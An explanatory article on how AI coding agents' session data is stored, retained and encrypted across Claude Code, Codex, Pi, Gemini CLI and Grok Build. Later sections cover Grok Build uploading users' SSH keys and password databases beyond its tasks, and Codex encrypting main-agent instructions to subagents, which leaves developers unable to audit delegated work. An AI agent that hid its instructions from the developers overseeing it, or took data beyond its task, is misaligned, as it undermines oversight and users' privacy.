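# Storing, moving and preserving the session data of AI coding agents

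## What is a coding-agent session?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. It reads and changes a project's files, runs commands and reports back to the developer. The model runs on the servers of a provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A program called the harness runs on the developer's side. It sends the model prompts, carries out the actions the model requests and saves a record of the work. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Pi (from the company Earendil) are harnesses.

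A session is one continuing piece of work with a coding agent, including everything needed to resume it. Some makers use the word more narrowly. Anthropic, in documentation current in November 2026, defines a session as the conversation history: the developer's prompts, the agent's tool calls, their results and the model's responses. These sessions "persist the conversation, not the filesystem". A developer who reopens last week's session therefore gets back the whole conversation about a file, but finds the file as it is today. Much of the difficulty with stored sessions comes from the difference between these two meanings.

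### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The harness turns that text into work by running a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex and Anthropic describes in nearly the same terms for Claude Code:

1. The developer types a request. The harness adds it to the end of a prompt that already holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts about the machine.
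2. The harness sends the prompt to the provider, and the model generates a reply.
3. If the reply contains a tool call (a request to read a file, say, or to run a command), the harness carries it out, sometimes after asking the developer for permission.
4. The harness appends the tool call and its result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back for another model call, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
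6. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the developer as the final message and waits.

If the developer refuses permission in step 3, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and usually tries another way. The loop can also stop early. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of passes or the money spent. A run that hits the cap ends with an error and no final message, so a transcript may end abruptly.

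Sources define "turn" differently. For Bolin, a turn runs from the developer's message to the agent's final answer and may include hundreds of tool calls, while Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn. The term "model call" is unambiguous and means one prompt sent and one reply received.

### A worked example: the failing date test

Suppose a developer's project has a function that parses dates, and one of its tests fails. The developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads the file, edits it, runs the tests, and then hands one job to a subagent, a second agent that works on part of the task. A harness might save the session as the following eight records, in JSONL, a text format with one JSON record per line:

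```json
{"id":1,"parent":null,"type":"user","text":"test_parse_date fails: 03/04/2026 should be 3 April, we get 4 March. Fix it."}
{"id":2,"parent":1,"type":"assistant","calls":[{"call":"a","tool":"read","path":"dates.py"}]}
{"id":3,"parent":2,"type":"results","results":[{"call":"a","output":"def parse_date(s): return datetime.strptime(s, '%m/%d/%Y').date()"}]}
{"id":4,"parent":3,"type":"assistant","calls":[{"call":"b","tool":"edit","path":"dates.py","old":"%m/%d/%Y","new":"%d/%m/%Y"},{"call":"c","tool":"shell","command":"pytest test_dates.py"}]}
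{"id":5,"parent":4,"type":"results","results":[{"call":"b","output":"1 replacement"},{"call":"c","output":"6 passed"}]}
{"id":6,"parent":5,"type":"assistant","calls":[{"call":"d","tool":"subagent","task":"Find every caller of parse_date. Does any pass month-first dates?"}]}
{"id":7,"parent":6,"type":"results","results":[{"call":"d","output":"Two callers, invoice.py and report.py. Both pass day-first dates."}]}
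{"id":8,"parent":7,"type":"assistant","text":"parse_date read the month first. It now reads the day first, and all 6 tests pass. No other code needs changing."}
```

Each "assistant" record comes from one model call, so the main agent made four calls. The "parent" field links each record to the one before it, and the short "call" labels match each result to the request that produced it. According to Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, real Claude Code records also include a session identifier, a timestamp, the working directory, the program version and, on the model's replies, the number of tokens used (a token is a unit of text, roughly a word). Claude Code stores tool results under user messages, whereas this example gives them their own type.

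The subagent in record 7 presumably searched the project and opened several files before it answered, but the main transcript holds only its conclusion. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, too, only the subagent's final response returns to the main agent, which saves space in the main agent's prompt. Pearce found the subagent's own steps in a separate file. Anyone who copied only the eight records could not check whether the subagent missed a caller.

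### The layers of a session

The eight records are the readable transcript. The agent's work also depended on things the transcript contains only partly or not at all.

| Layer | In the date-parsing example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable transcript | The eight records | The developer's machine, sometimes the provider as well |
| Hidden reasoning | The text the model generated for itself before each reply | The provider, or the developer's machine in encrypted form |
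| System prompt and tool definitions | General instructions, and descriptions of the read, edit, shell and subagent tools | The harness, plus text that the provider adds |
| Project files | dates.py, test_dates.py and the two callers | The developer's disk |
| Machine environment | The installed versions of Python and pytest, the operating system | The developer's machine |
| Cached working state | Numbers the model computed from the prompt so far | The provider's processors |

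Hidden reasoning is the text some models generate to work through a problem before they answer. In the Codex session that Bolin analyzes, the harness receives a short readable summary of this reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI can decrypt. The harness then sends both back with the next request.

The system prompt and tool definitions shape every reply. According to Bolin, a Codex prompt contains a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, the tool definitions, instructions specific to the model, a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the developer, and a note giving the current folder and the name of the command shell. The note omits the installed version of Python, so in the date example the transcript would include the version only if a command printed it.

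The economics of long sessions depend on the cached working state. Lockwood (2026), in *What are KV caches really?*, divides a model's work on a request into two steps. In the prefill step, the model processes the whole prompt, which the user notices as a lag before the first word appears. In the decode step, the model generates its reply token by token. During prefill, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token of the prompt, and every later token draws on them. The provider can keep these numbers in a key/value cache, or KV cache, to avoid computing them again.

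### Resending the history

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In a stateless call, the harness therefore sends the entire history every time, and the provider doesn't need to store anything afterwards. In the date-parsing session, the fourth request contains the opening instructions and records 1 to 7 in full.

This adds up quickly. If each call adds k tokens to the history, the first request carries k tokens, the second 2k and the n-th nk. The total sent over n calls is

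k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2.

If each of 100 calls adds 2,000 tokens, the last request contains 200,000 tokens and all the requests together contain 10.1 million, about fifty times the length of the history. Doubling the session to 200 calls roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million. These totals exclude the system prompt and tool definitions, which add another million tokens over 100 calls if they take up 10,000 tokens in each request.

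The alternative is server-side state, in which the provider keeps the history and gives the harness an identifier to send with each batch of new items. OpenAI has offered this through the `previous_response_id` parameter. In January 2026, Bolin explained that Codex did not use it because stateless requests were simpler for the provider and suited customers who had opted into Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data. Running the model generally cost more than the network traffic anyway.

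That reasoning held for about three months. In April, Yu and Nathan (2026) reported in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that Codex had moved most of its traffic to a connection that stays open between calls. OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, could generate around 1,000 tokens per second, compared with about 65 for earlier flagship models. At that speed, the time spent checking and converting the full history before each call became noticeable. While the connection is open, OpenAI's server keeps the earlier items, the tool definitions and the already converted tokens in memory, so Codex sends only what is new. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documentation (current in late November 2026), runs with 20 or more tool calls finish up to roughly 40% faster this way. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same design.

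This state can be kept in memory alone, which makes it compatible with Zero Data Retention but also easy to lose. If the server no longer has the identifier in memory, it may be able to reload the history from disk, provided the developer allowed storage. Otherwise the request fails with a `previous_response_not_found` error, and the harness has to start a new chain by sending the full history from its own copy. To recover from a dropped connection, a harness therefore still needs a complete local record, even though it seldom sends one.

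### Prompt caching and compaction

Resending text and recomputing it are separate kinds of work, and prompt caching reduces only the second. When a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored keys and values for that shared beginning and runs prefill only on what follows. In the 100-call session, prefill then covers about 200,000 tokens instead of 10.1 million. Bolin says this changes growth from quadratic to linear, which is right for the number of tokens the model has to process. However, each new token still has to draw on all the cached ones, so calls late in a long session take somewhat more computation than early ones.

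The match must be exact from the first token on, so harnesses treat the history as append-only. If a user changes the working directory mid-session, Codex appends a new message about the change and leaves the old one alone. Codex once caused cache misses just by listing the tools from external servers in an inconsistent order.

When the prompt is laid out well, nearly all of the input can come from the cache. *Prompt Caching in Practice* (Raja, 2026) reports a 65-turn coding run in which 98.1% of the input did. One request used 57,962 cached tokens, added 113 to the cache, and included 2 uncached tokens. These figures come from a single developer, but the proportions match what one would calculate for a long history that grows in small steps.

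Developers still pay for cached tokens, at a lower rate. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) describes discounts of up to 90% for shared beginnings reused within a 30-minute window. At the full discount, the 100-call session's 200,000 new input tokens and 9.9 million cached ones together cost as much as 1.19 million uncached tokens. The cached tokens make up over four-fifths of that cost, and their cost still grows with the square of the session's length. Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, similarly concludes that reading cached context with Anthropic's Fable 5 model costs developers more than the model's output does.

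The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, also limits a growing history. As Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains, the provider rejects a request that exceeds it. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a long session with shorter text, often a summary, so that work can continue. The model may then lack details from the original messages, even if the harness keeps those messages on disk.

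### Canonical and derived state

Different parties control the many layers of a session, so a developer needs to know which ones to keep. Two programmers argued about this publicly in November 2025. *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (Ronacher, 2025) borrows a distinction from the local-first software movement, which works on programs whose users and servers each hold a copy of the data and may lose contact with each other. Canonical state is the data that must be kept because nothing else can regenerate it. Derived state is whatever a program can recompute from the canonical state.

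In the date-parsing session, the developer's request is clearly canonical. The model's replies are too, because models choose their tokens partly at random and a second run might produce a different fix. The KV cache is derived because running the same tokens through the same model rebuilds it. The result "6 passed" is harder to classify, because a developer can regenerate it only with the same files and a matching Python installation.

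Ronacher complained that the providers' interfaces blur this distinction. They present a conversation as a list of messages, but the provider adds text the developer never sees, withholds the reasoning, and sometimes keeps the history on its own servers. The developer and the provider then hold different parts of the same state and have few ways to bring them back into agreement. Ronacher had seen OpenAI's server-side conversations get stuck beyond recovery, and could not tell what would happen if only one side received an update. He suggested designing an interface around synchronisation, in which the history is a log that both sides extend and can replay from the start, though he did not claim to know its right form.

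Zechner (2025), who created Pi, replied the same day in *Armin is wrong and here's why*. He thinks ordinary messages are an adequate abstraction. Providers train their models on text already divided into system, user and assistant messages, so the message list closely matches what the model processes. He also sees no synchronisation problem in the encrypted blocks. The harness stores what the provider sent and returns it unchanged, as a web browser does with a cookie, so there are no competing versions to reconcile. On this view, the list of messages, tool calls and file references is the canonical state, and everything on the provider's side is "derived scratchpad state".

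Zechner uses the word "derived" loosely here. Nobody can recompute lost reasoning from the messages, because the model generated it by the same partly random process as its replies. His argument supports the weaker but plausible claim that a session can usually do without the reasoning. For example, the repaired dates.py works whether or not anyone can recover the model's reasons for the edit. He also concedes that the loss would be catastrophic in one case. Some providers give the model a container, a small computer of its own on the provider's servers, and files that the agent builds up there may exist nowhere else. He recommends running such environments oneself and treating their contents as canonical.

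Zechner and Ronacher agree more about practice than the title of Zechner's reply suggests. Zechner shares Ronacher's criticism of OpenAI's server-side conversations and advises developers to treat them as a cache and store the full session locally. This advice fits the instruction in OpenAI's current documentation to replay the full input when an identifier has expired. In January 2026 Ronacher wrote that Pi sessions can mix messages from several providers and that Pi makes little use of provider-specific features.

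Zechner's position depends on the local message list containing everything that matters, but providers have since hidden more of the session from users. By July 2026, Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) described the transcript on a user's machine as only "a partial view" of the session. Among its examples are instructions to subagents that the harness receives only in encrypted form. In the date-parsing session, this would make the task in record 6 unreadable to the user.

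## Where are sessions stored, and for how long?

An agent that runs on the developer's computer can leave two records. The harness writes a transcript to a folder in the developer's home directory, and the provider may keep the contents of each request it receives. Each record has its own retention rules. If the agent runs on the provider's machines, the developer may have no local copy.

Four documents cover the local defaults: Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Google's *Session management* (for its Gemini CLI harness) and Pi's *Session File Format*. In the paths below, `~` means the home directory.

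| Harness | Date of information | Location | Format | Kept by default | Is the format documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/` | JSONL, one file per session | 30 days after last use | No. Anthropic treats it as internal |
| Codex | March to June 2026 | `~/.codex/sessions/`, in dated folders | JSONL, one file per session, plus an index | No age limit given | Storage settings only |
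| Gemini CLI | June to August 2026 | `~/.gemini/tmp/<project_hash>/chats/` | JSON, one file per session (as of December 2025) | 30 days | Contents listed, file format not given |
| Pi | October 2026 | `~/.pi/agent/sessions/--<path>--/` | JSONL, one file per session | Until the user deletes it | Yes, entry by entry |

OpenAI's example of a saved Codex transcript is a single file, `~/.codex/history.jsonl`. Users can turn off saving or cap the file's size. With a cap, Codex drops the oldest entries first. The detailed records are in `~/.codex/sessions`, which a sample prompt in OpenAI's *Codex* documentation from March 2026 has the agent look through. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one JSONL file per session there, in folders by year, month and day. *Codex CLI Session History* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that Codex indexes these files in SQLite, a small database format, to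 make searching fast. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the size cap applies to these files too. Users have also been able to archive sessions since June 2026, according to *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026).

Gemini CLI saves prompts, replies, tool inputs and outputs, token counts and, when available, summaries of the model's reasoning. Google doesn't give the file format, but *Gemini CLI Session Files Structure* (lin-guanguo, 2025) describes a single JSON file for each session. When Google introduced automatic saving, in *Pick up exactly where you left off with Session Management*, users had to turn on automatic deletion themselves. By June 2026 it was on by default at 30 days, and Google's settings list from August gives the same values. A developer who never opened the settings file could therefore have started losing sessions older than 30 days just by updating. Deleting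 a session also removes its plans, tool outputs and activity logs.

Most individual users have since lost access to Gemini CLI. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, it stopped serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, and Google directs those users to a successor, Antigravity. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) explains that organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and users with paid API keys keep access. The change affects access to the service, so it should not delete session files already on a developer's disk, but consumers without a paid key can no longer continue those sessions in Gemini CLI.

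### Claude Code's files

Suppose the date-parsing project is in the folder `/home/ana/invoices`. Claude Code replaces every character in that path that isn't a letter or digit with a hyphen, and saves the session as `~/.claude/projects/-home-ana-invoices/<session-id>.jsonl`. If the converted name is longer than 200 characters, Claude Code shortens it and adds a hash, a code computed from the full path. If Ana renames the project folder, Claude Code saves new sessions under the new name, and the earlier sessions stay under the old one.

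Each line holds a message, a tool call or result, a record of a request to the model, or metadata. According to Anthropic, the file can also include the system prompt, the tool definitions and any instruction files that Claude Code sent with the developer's messages, so it may cover more of the session than the eight records in the worked example. All of this is plain text protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so a password printed by a command is readable in the transcript.

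Although the session files are readable, Anthropic warns that their format changes between versions and that any release may break a script that reads them directly. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Session Management*, a page for developers building on Claude Code, described a transcript format. Outsiders have since written their own descriptions. *Claude Code Transcript Format* (2026) lists a `uuid` for each line and a `parentUuid` that links it to the previous message, much like the "parent" field in the worked example. Such a description may not match versions other than the one its writer examined.

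Anthropic points developers to supported methods instead. The `/export` command writes the conversation as plain text for a person to read. Programs can use structured output and hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs at set moments. A hook that runs when a session ends receives the transcript's path, so it can copy the file to an archive before the retention period runs out.

### The 30-day rule and the value 0

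The `cleanupPeriodDays` setting determines how long Claude Code keeps transcripts. The default is 30 days and the minimum is 1. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code looks for expired transcripts in the background after a session starts and deletes them without showing a message. Users usually first notice a deletion when an old session is missing from the list of sessions to resume.

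The period runs from a session's last use, not from the day it began. Starting a new session triggers the deletion, so a developer who leaves Claude Code closed for three months loses nothing until the next launch. Copying the folder or raising the setting before then can preserve old work.

Users have complained about the default retention period for at least a year. Willison (2025), who had 379 MB of transcripts at the time, called it "nasty" and recommended setting it to 99999 days, or about 274 years. tsukuboshi (2026) wrote in July, in *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, that they had looked through their old conversations and found none more than a month old. dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* reports similar complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page. Raising the value does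 not recover transcripts that have already been deleted.

Unofficial guides disagree about what setting it to 0 does, and one site, brewpirate, gives two opposite answers. Its *Cleanup & Retention* page says that 0 keeps transcripts indefinitely, while *How Sessions Work* lists 0 among the settings that stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. If the second page is right, a developer who chose 0 to turn off deletion would have no transcripts of later sessions.

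Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 supports neither. A value of 0 fails validation, and Anthropic recommends a large number such as 3650 for long retention. A developer who wants no transcripts can set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` instead. The unofficial pages may describe earlier versions. The mistake is also easy to make because a neighbouring setting for Anthropic's desktop applications, `desktopSessionCleanupPeriodDays`, accepts 0 and treats it as "no age limit".

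Setting the retention period to 0 is invalid, but it may still stop deletion by accident. Claude Code pauses the clean-up when it can't safely determine the retention period, which can happen when a settings file contains errors. It then shows a warning in `/status` until the developer fixes the file. This safeguard against deleting too much is a poor way to keep an archive.

There are several exceptions to the 30 days:

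- Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code keeps transcripts of sessions that the user started or last continued in the Claude Desktop or Cowork applications at any age. An organisation's own settings, or Anthropic's configuration for US health data, can bring the shorter period back.
- Notes that Claude Code saves for itself about a project, which Anthropic calls auto memory, stay when the transcripts go.
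- The agent's temporary files normally last as long as the transcript, but they are in the system's temporary folder, which the operating system may clear on a restart. A transcript can therefore refer to a helper script that no longer exists.

`claude purge` immediately deletes a project's transcripts, its auto memory and the matching lines in the prompt history. `claude rm` deletes a background session but leaves its transcript on disk. Heap snapshots, which a developer can make for debugging, are copies of the program's memory and contain the full conversation. Neither `claude purge` nor the 30-day clean-up deletes them.

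### Pi's documented format

The first line of a Pi session file is a header with the format's version number, the session's identifier, the time and the project folder. Nearly every line after that is an entry with a type, an `id` and a `parentId`, which is the `id` of the entry before it. Two entries can have the same parent, so the file can hold a tree of alternative conversations.

In the date-parsing session, suppose Ana decides after record 8 that she would have preferred a different fix. She goes back to record 3, where the agent had read the file but not yet changed it, and switches to another model. With most fields left out, Pi would add entries like these:

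```json
{"type":"branch_summary","id":"9","parentId":"3","fromId":"8","summary":"Made parse_date read the day first. All 6 tests passed."}
{"type":"model_change","id":"10","parentId":"9","provider":"openai","modelId":"model-b"}
{"type":"message","id":"11","parentId":"10","message":{"role":"user","content":"Let callers pass the date format instead."}}
```

Pi builds the next prompt by starting at the newest entry and following the parent links back to the first, through 11, 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1. Entries 4 to 8 stay in the file, but they are on the abandoned branch, so the prompt contains the summary in entry 9 instead of them. The file also keeps the model change. Each reply is stored with the name of the model that produced it, which matters when the user has selected a "virtual model" that passes requests on to one of several real ones.

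Compaction uses the same links. If Pi had compacted the original session after record 8, it would have added an entry with a written summary and a `firstKeptEntryId` field. With that field set to 6, the next prompt would contain the summary, records 6, 7 and 8, and anything added later. Records 1 to 5 would remain in the file, available for comparison with the summary. The compaction entry also stores the complete system prompt and tool definitions then in use.

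Pi can also hide or replace a single earlier message by adding a `context_edit` entry, which changes what the model receives from then on but leaves the original message unchanged. The file read from top to bottom therefore differs from what the model received, but a reader can work out the difference because the edits, summaries and system prompt changes are all entries on the same tree.

The version number changes when the format does. Version 1 was a simple sequence of entries, version 2 introduced the tree, and version 3 renamed one kind of message. Pi automatically converts older files to version 3 when it loads them.

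Outsiders describe Claude Code's session files as JSONL with each message linked to its parent, much like Pi's. The two makers differ more in what they commit to. Pi's documentation defines each type of entry and links to the source code, so a programmer could write a reader for old sessions even if Pi disappeared. A programmer who writes one for Claude Code has to check it again after every release. Pi also leaves deletion to the user, who can remove a file by hand or from the list of sessions. That suits archiving, but anyone who has to delete old data on a schedule must set that up separately.

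### What the provider keeps

Deleting a local transcript doesn't delete the provider's data. Anthropic's *Data usage*, in a version from May 2026, gives these periods for Claude Code:

| Data held by Anthropic | How long |
|---|---|
| Consumer accounts (Free, Pro, Max) that allow use for model improvement | 5 years |
| Consumer accounts that don't allow it | 30 days |
| Commercial accounts (Team, Enterprise, API), standard terms | 30 days |
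| Organisations with zero data retention | No storage on the server, with exceptions |
| Transcripts that a user sends with the `/feedback` command | 5 years |
| Transcripts that a user agrees to share after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |

A consumer who allows model improvement and keeps the default settings can thus lose the local transcript after a month, while Anthropic keeps its data from the same session for nearly five years longer. Raising `cleanupPeriodDays` extends only the local period. On a standard commercial account, both periods are 30 days unless the developer changes the local one.

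Zero data retention has exceptions too. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, if Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. A policy that took effect on 9 June 2026 also requires retention for what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models, and its documentation includes Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the models covered. If an organisation's terms don't permit one of these models, Claude Code hides or disables it and the server rejects any request for it.

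Codex reaches OpenAI's models through the Responses API. Developers using this API can choose whether OpenAI stores the history, according to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documentation. A court can override a provider's usual retention periods. In 2025, during its lawsuit with The New York Times, OpenAI told users that a court order was forcing it to retain consumer ChatGPT and API content.

### Agents that run on the provider's machines

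Claude Code on the web copies the developer's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex cloud, runs in containers that OpenAI manages. In both cases, the provider holds the working copy of the project and the machine environment, which stay with the developer when an agent runs locally. Unless somebody copies out the files that the agent creates there, the developer may lose them, which is the only loss that Zechner considers catastrophic.

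Anthropic stores the log of a web session and applies the retention periods for the user's account type to both the session data and the code. The web version's list of sessions is separate from the terminal's. A user can delete a session at any time, which permanently removes what Anthropic calls its "event data". Transcripts that the user has already sent as feedback have a separate five-year retention period. *Data usage* gives no specific rule for closed accounts and refers readers to the terms of service and privacy policy for full details. Anyone who may need the log later should save a copy before deleting the session or giving up the account.

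The finished code normally comes back to the developer through Git, but the log doesn't. As a partial substitute, OpenAI lets an organisation have Codex cloud send events to its own server using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting program logs, provided the organisation has approved that server's address for network access. The events include approval decisions, tool results with a snippet of the output, and prompts with their text removed unless the organisation asks for it. They record activity in less detail than a transcript. The export is off by default, so it is useful only to organisations that set it up beforehand.

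### Grok Build's change of default

Running the harness locally doesn't guarantee that the code stays local. Over the weekend of 11–12 July 2026, a security researcher reported that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent (recent news reports call the company SpaceXAI), was uploading far more of customers' repositories than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

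In the researcher's test, according to Noqta, Grok Build sent about 192 KB through one channel for model requests and uploaded 5.10 GB through a second channel for storage. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the uploads, because the server controlled retention and training separately. Noqta's figures are secondhand, but Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, relays a consistent account from a user who ran the program in a home directory and saw it upload SSH keys, photos and a password database.

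CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reports that the company says it switched off default retention for all Grok Build users on 12 July and began deleting the coding data it had kept. On 13 July the security researcher CereLab reported that the company's server was now sending the program an instruction, `disable_codebase_upload: true`, that stopped the uploads without users having to install an update. Elon Musk promised that the company would delete all user data uploaded until then, and the company released Grok Build's source code. It said it had never kept code or session traces from customers with zero-retention agreements.

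According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), by 28 July the company's documentation had new sections on how zero data retention applies to Grok Build, privacy controls under the commands `/privacy` and `/settings`, and a consent screen for data retention. The screen suggests that users were by then asked about retention, which had previously happened by default.

Outsiders can check the published source code to see what the program is able to upload, but they can't tell what it will upload, because that instruction comes from the server. Researchers pointed out that the company could reverse the instruction at any time. Outsiders also can't see whether the company has finished deleting the earlier data. Axios notes that developers whose repositories contained passwords or access keys may need to replace them anyway, because deletion can't undo an earlier exposure.

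## Which parts of a session can only the provider read?

Grok Build uploaded readable code from developers' machines to the company's servers. Providers also send encrypted session data that the developer can store but can't read. The harness saves each piece, called an opaque item, and returns it with later requests. Only the provider has the key, whereas the owner of a computer can usually decrypt the data on it.

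Codex sessions can contain three kinds of item that only the provider can read: the model's hidden reasoning, compacted history and, since June 2026, the main agent's instructions to its subagents.

### Encrypted reasoning

Suppose Ana runs the date-parsing session in Codex. Before the model asks to run the tests, it works through the problem in text that Ana never sees. Her harness receives only the short summary and the block of encrypted text, or ciphertext, that Bolin describes. With most fields left out, this reasoning item and the tool call after it might look like this:

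```json
{"type":"reasoning","summary":"Checking whether parse_date reads the day or the month first","encrypted_content":"gAAAAAB..."}
{"type":"function_call","name":"shell","arguments":"pytest test_dates.py","call_id":"c"}
```

When Codex returns the ciphertext with the next request, OpenAI's server decrypts it so that the model can use the reasoning to choose the next step. Ana can read the full tool call but only a summary of the reasoning, and she can't check that summary against the full reasoning. OpenAI has documented this practice since May 2025, according to the article *Codex Is Still Open Source*.

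In January 2026, Codex avoided `previous_response_id` partly to support customers with Zero Data Retention. These customers can still benefit from earlier reasoning because their own machines store it as encrypted items. OpenAI keeps each customer's decryption key but none of the data.

Between requests, neither side can read the reasoning on its own. During a request, the server has both the key and the ciphertext and works with the plain text, so the arrangement limits what OpenAI stores but doesn't hide the session from OpenAI. It also leaves the customer responsible for the only copy, so if a zero-retention customer's disk fails without a backup, neither side can recover the reasoning.

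According to Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, Anthropic's thinking blocks and the thought signatures of Google's Gemini models are also encrypted, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold their models' raw reasoning from developers. Developers get the visible output, sometimes a summary, and an item to send back. Mozilla AI is building a product for developers who want to control their own session state, so it has an interest in presenting these features as lock-in, but its basic description of OpenAI's system matches Bolin's.

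### Encrypted compaction

In an early version of Codex, the compacted history was readable. The user typed `/compact`, Codex asked the model for a summary, and the resulting message became the start of the new prompt. Bolin explains that Codex later switched to a dedicated OpenAI compaction service, which it calls automatically once the conversation passes a set length. The service returns a shorter list of items to replace the old history, including a compaction item whose contents only OpenAI can decrypt.

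OpenAI's *Compaction* describes two ways to use the feature. A developer can set a threshold, 200,000 tokens in one example, and let the server compact the history during an ordinary request and return the encrypted item in the reply. Alternatively, the harness can send the whole history to the separate service and receive the compacted version. Both methods are compatible with Zero Data Retention, although OpenAI specifies that the first requires turning off storage with `store=false`.

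Compaction can leave some of the history readable. In a sample response from OpenAI, the user's original message stays in plain text beside the compaction item. xAI uses a compatible format, but the sample in its *Advanced API Usage* contains only an encrypted item, with an instruction to return it unmodified. Even with compatible formats, neither provider can read the other's encrypted items without the other's key.

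OpenAI describes the contents only in general terms. The item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", so it can include material from the hidden reasoning as well as the messages. Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. It's unclear from that phrase whether the ciphertext contains a written summary or some other representation that a person couldn't read even with the key.

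Suppose OpenAI compacts Ana's session after record 8, and she then asks the agent to support a customer who writes dates with the month first. The agent changes `parse_date` in a way that breaks `invoice.py`, although the subagent had reported that this file passes day-first dates. Compaction may have dropped the subagent's finding, or the model may still have had it and failed to use it. In Pi, Ana could open the compaction entry to see whether the finding was kept. In Codex, even a complete copy of the earlier messages would show only what the model received before compaction, not what remained afterward.

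### Encrypted instructions to subagents

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI merged a change into Codex's public source code that encrypts what a main agent tells its subagents. The change applies to MultiAgentV2, the newer of the two protocols Codex uses to coordinate several agents. It covers the message that starts a subagent, any later messages to it, and any further tasks. In the date-parsing session, record 6 used to contain the instruction to find every caller of `parse_date`. Under the new protocol it would look like this:

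```json
{"id":6,"parent":5,"type":"assistant","calls":[{"call":"d","tool":"subagent","task":"gAAAAAB..."}]}
```

*Codex Is Still Open Source* traces the path of such an instruction:

1. The main agent's model writes the task on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's interface encrypts the text before sending it to Ana's machine.
2. Codex saves the ciphertext without decrypting it.
3. To start the subagent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI.
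4. OpenAI's server decrypts it and gives the plain text to the subagent's model.

The saved record has two fields for the message. According to Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, the readable field, `content`, is now an empty string, and `encrypted_content` holds the ciphertext. A program written for the old records would therefore get an empty string instead of the task. In a second change, on 14 July, OpenAI removed the task text from the list of agents that Codex can display.

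The subagent's own work stays readable, including its commands, their output, its code changes and its final answer. Ana could see which files it searched, but not whether the main agent had asked it to find every caller or only those in one folder. If a third caller was found later, she wouldn't know which agent had made the mistake.

*Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting the task one agent gives another crosses a boundary, because a hidden task directs an agent to act, while hidden reasoning only helps a model think. The distinction is not absolute, since reasoning also leads to actions, but the developer can read the tool call when the main agent acts on its reasoning. When the agent delegates a task, the substance of the tool call is encrypted, which matters for anyone who relies on transcripts for an audit.

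#### Models affected and reported failures

The encryption reached users in stages. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the encryption's first release to version 0.138.0 on 8 June. Version 0.144.4, released on 14 July, made MultiAgentV2 the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger variants of OpenAI's model at the time, and their users could no longer avoid the encryption. The smallest variant, Luna, stayed on the older protocol, which kept instructions readable.

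Sources disagree about whether GPT-5.5 still uses the encrypted protocol when the user has switched it off. Vaughan, relying on a user's bug report, lists it among the models that do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* confirms that it did for a while, but reports that OpenAI has apparently moved the model back to readable instructions. The bug report may predate that change.

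Encryption also introduced a new way for a session to fail. According to The Decoder, several developers reported subagents that couldn't start work because the server couldn't decrypt the task. This sometimes happened even when both agents used the same model, so a model mismatch can't explain every case. The user can't copy the task into a new session by hand, because the only local copy is the ciphertext that the server couldn't decrypt.

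#### The proposal for an audit copy

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov (ignatremizov), chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, reported on GitHub in *Regression* that versions of OpenAI's Codex after 0.137.0 had lost the readable record of subagents' tasks. He proposed that Codex keep delivering the encrypted message and also save a readable copy for the user in the local history.

Remizov demonstrated the idea in a fork (modified version) of Codex. Vaughan describes three settings in the fork: encrypted messages alone, encrypted messages with an audit copy, and plain text. The fork limits each message to 8 KiB, about 8,000 characters of English, so that audit copies don't grow without bound. It also shows the task in the terminal and keeps the record when the user resumes a session.

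The client has no key, so it can't produce the copy by decrypting the message. The proposal therefore adds a separate, unencrypted field for the readable task. Either the main agent's model or OpenAI's server would have to fill that field, and only OpenAI could confirm that the text matched the encrypted instruction. An audit copy would still be far more useful to Ana than an empty string, but she'd have to trust that it was accurate.

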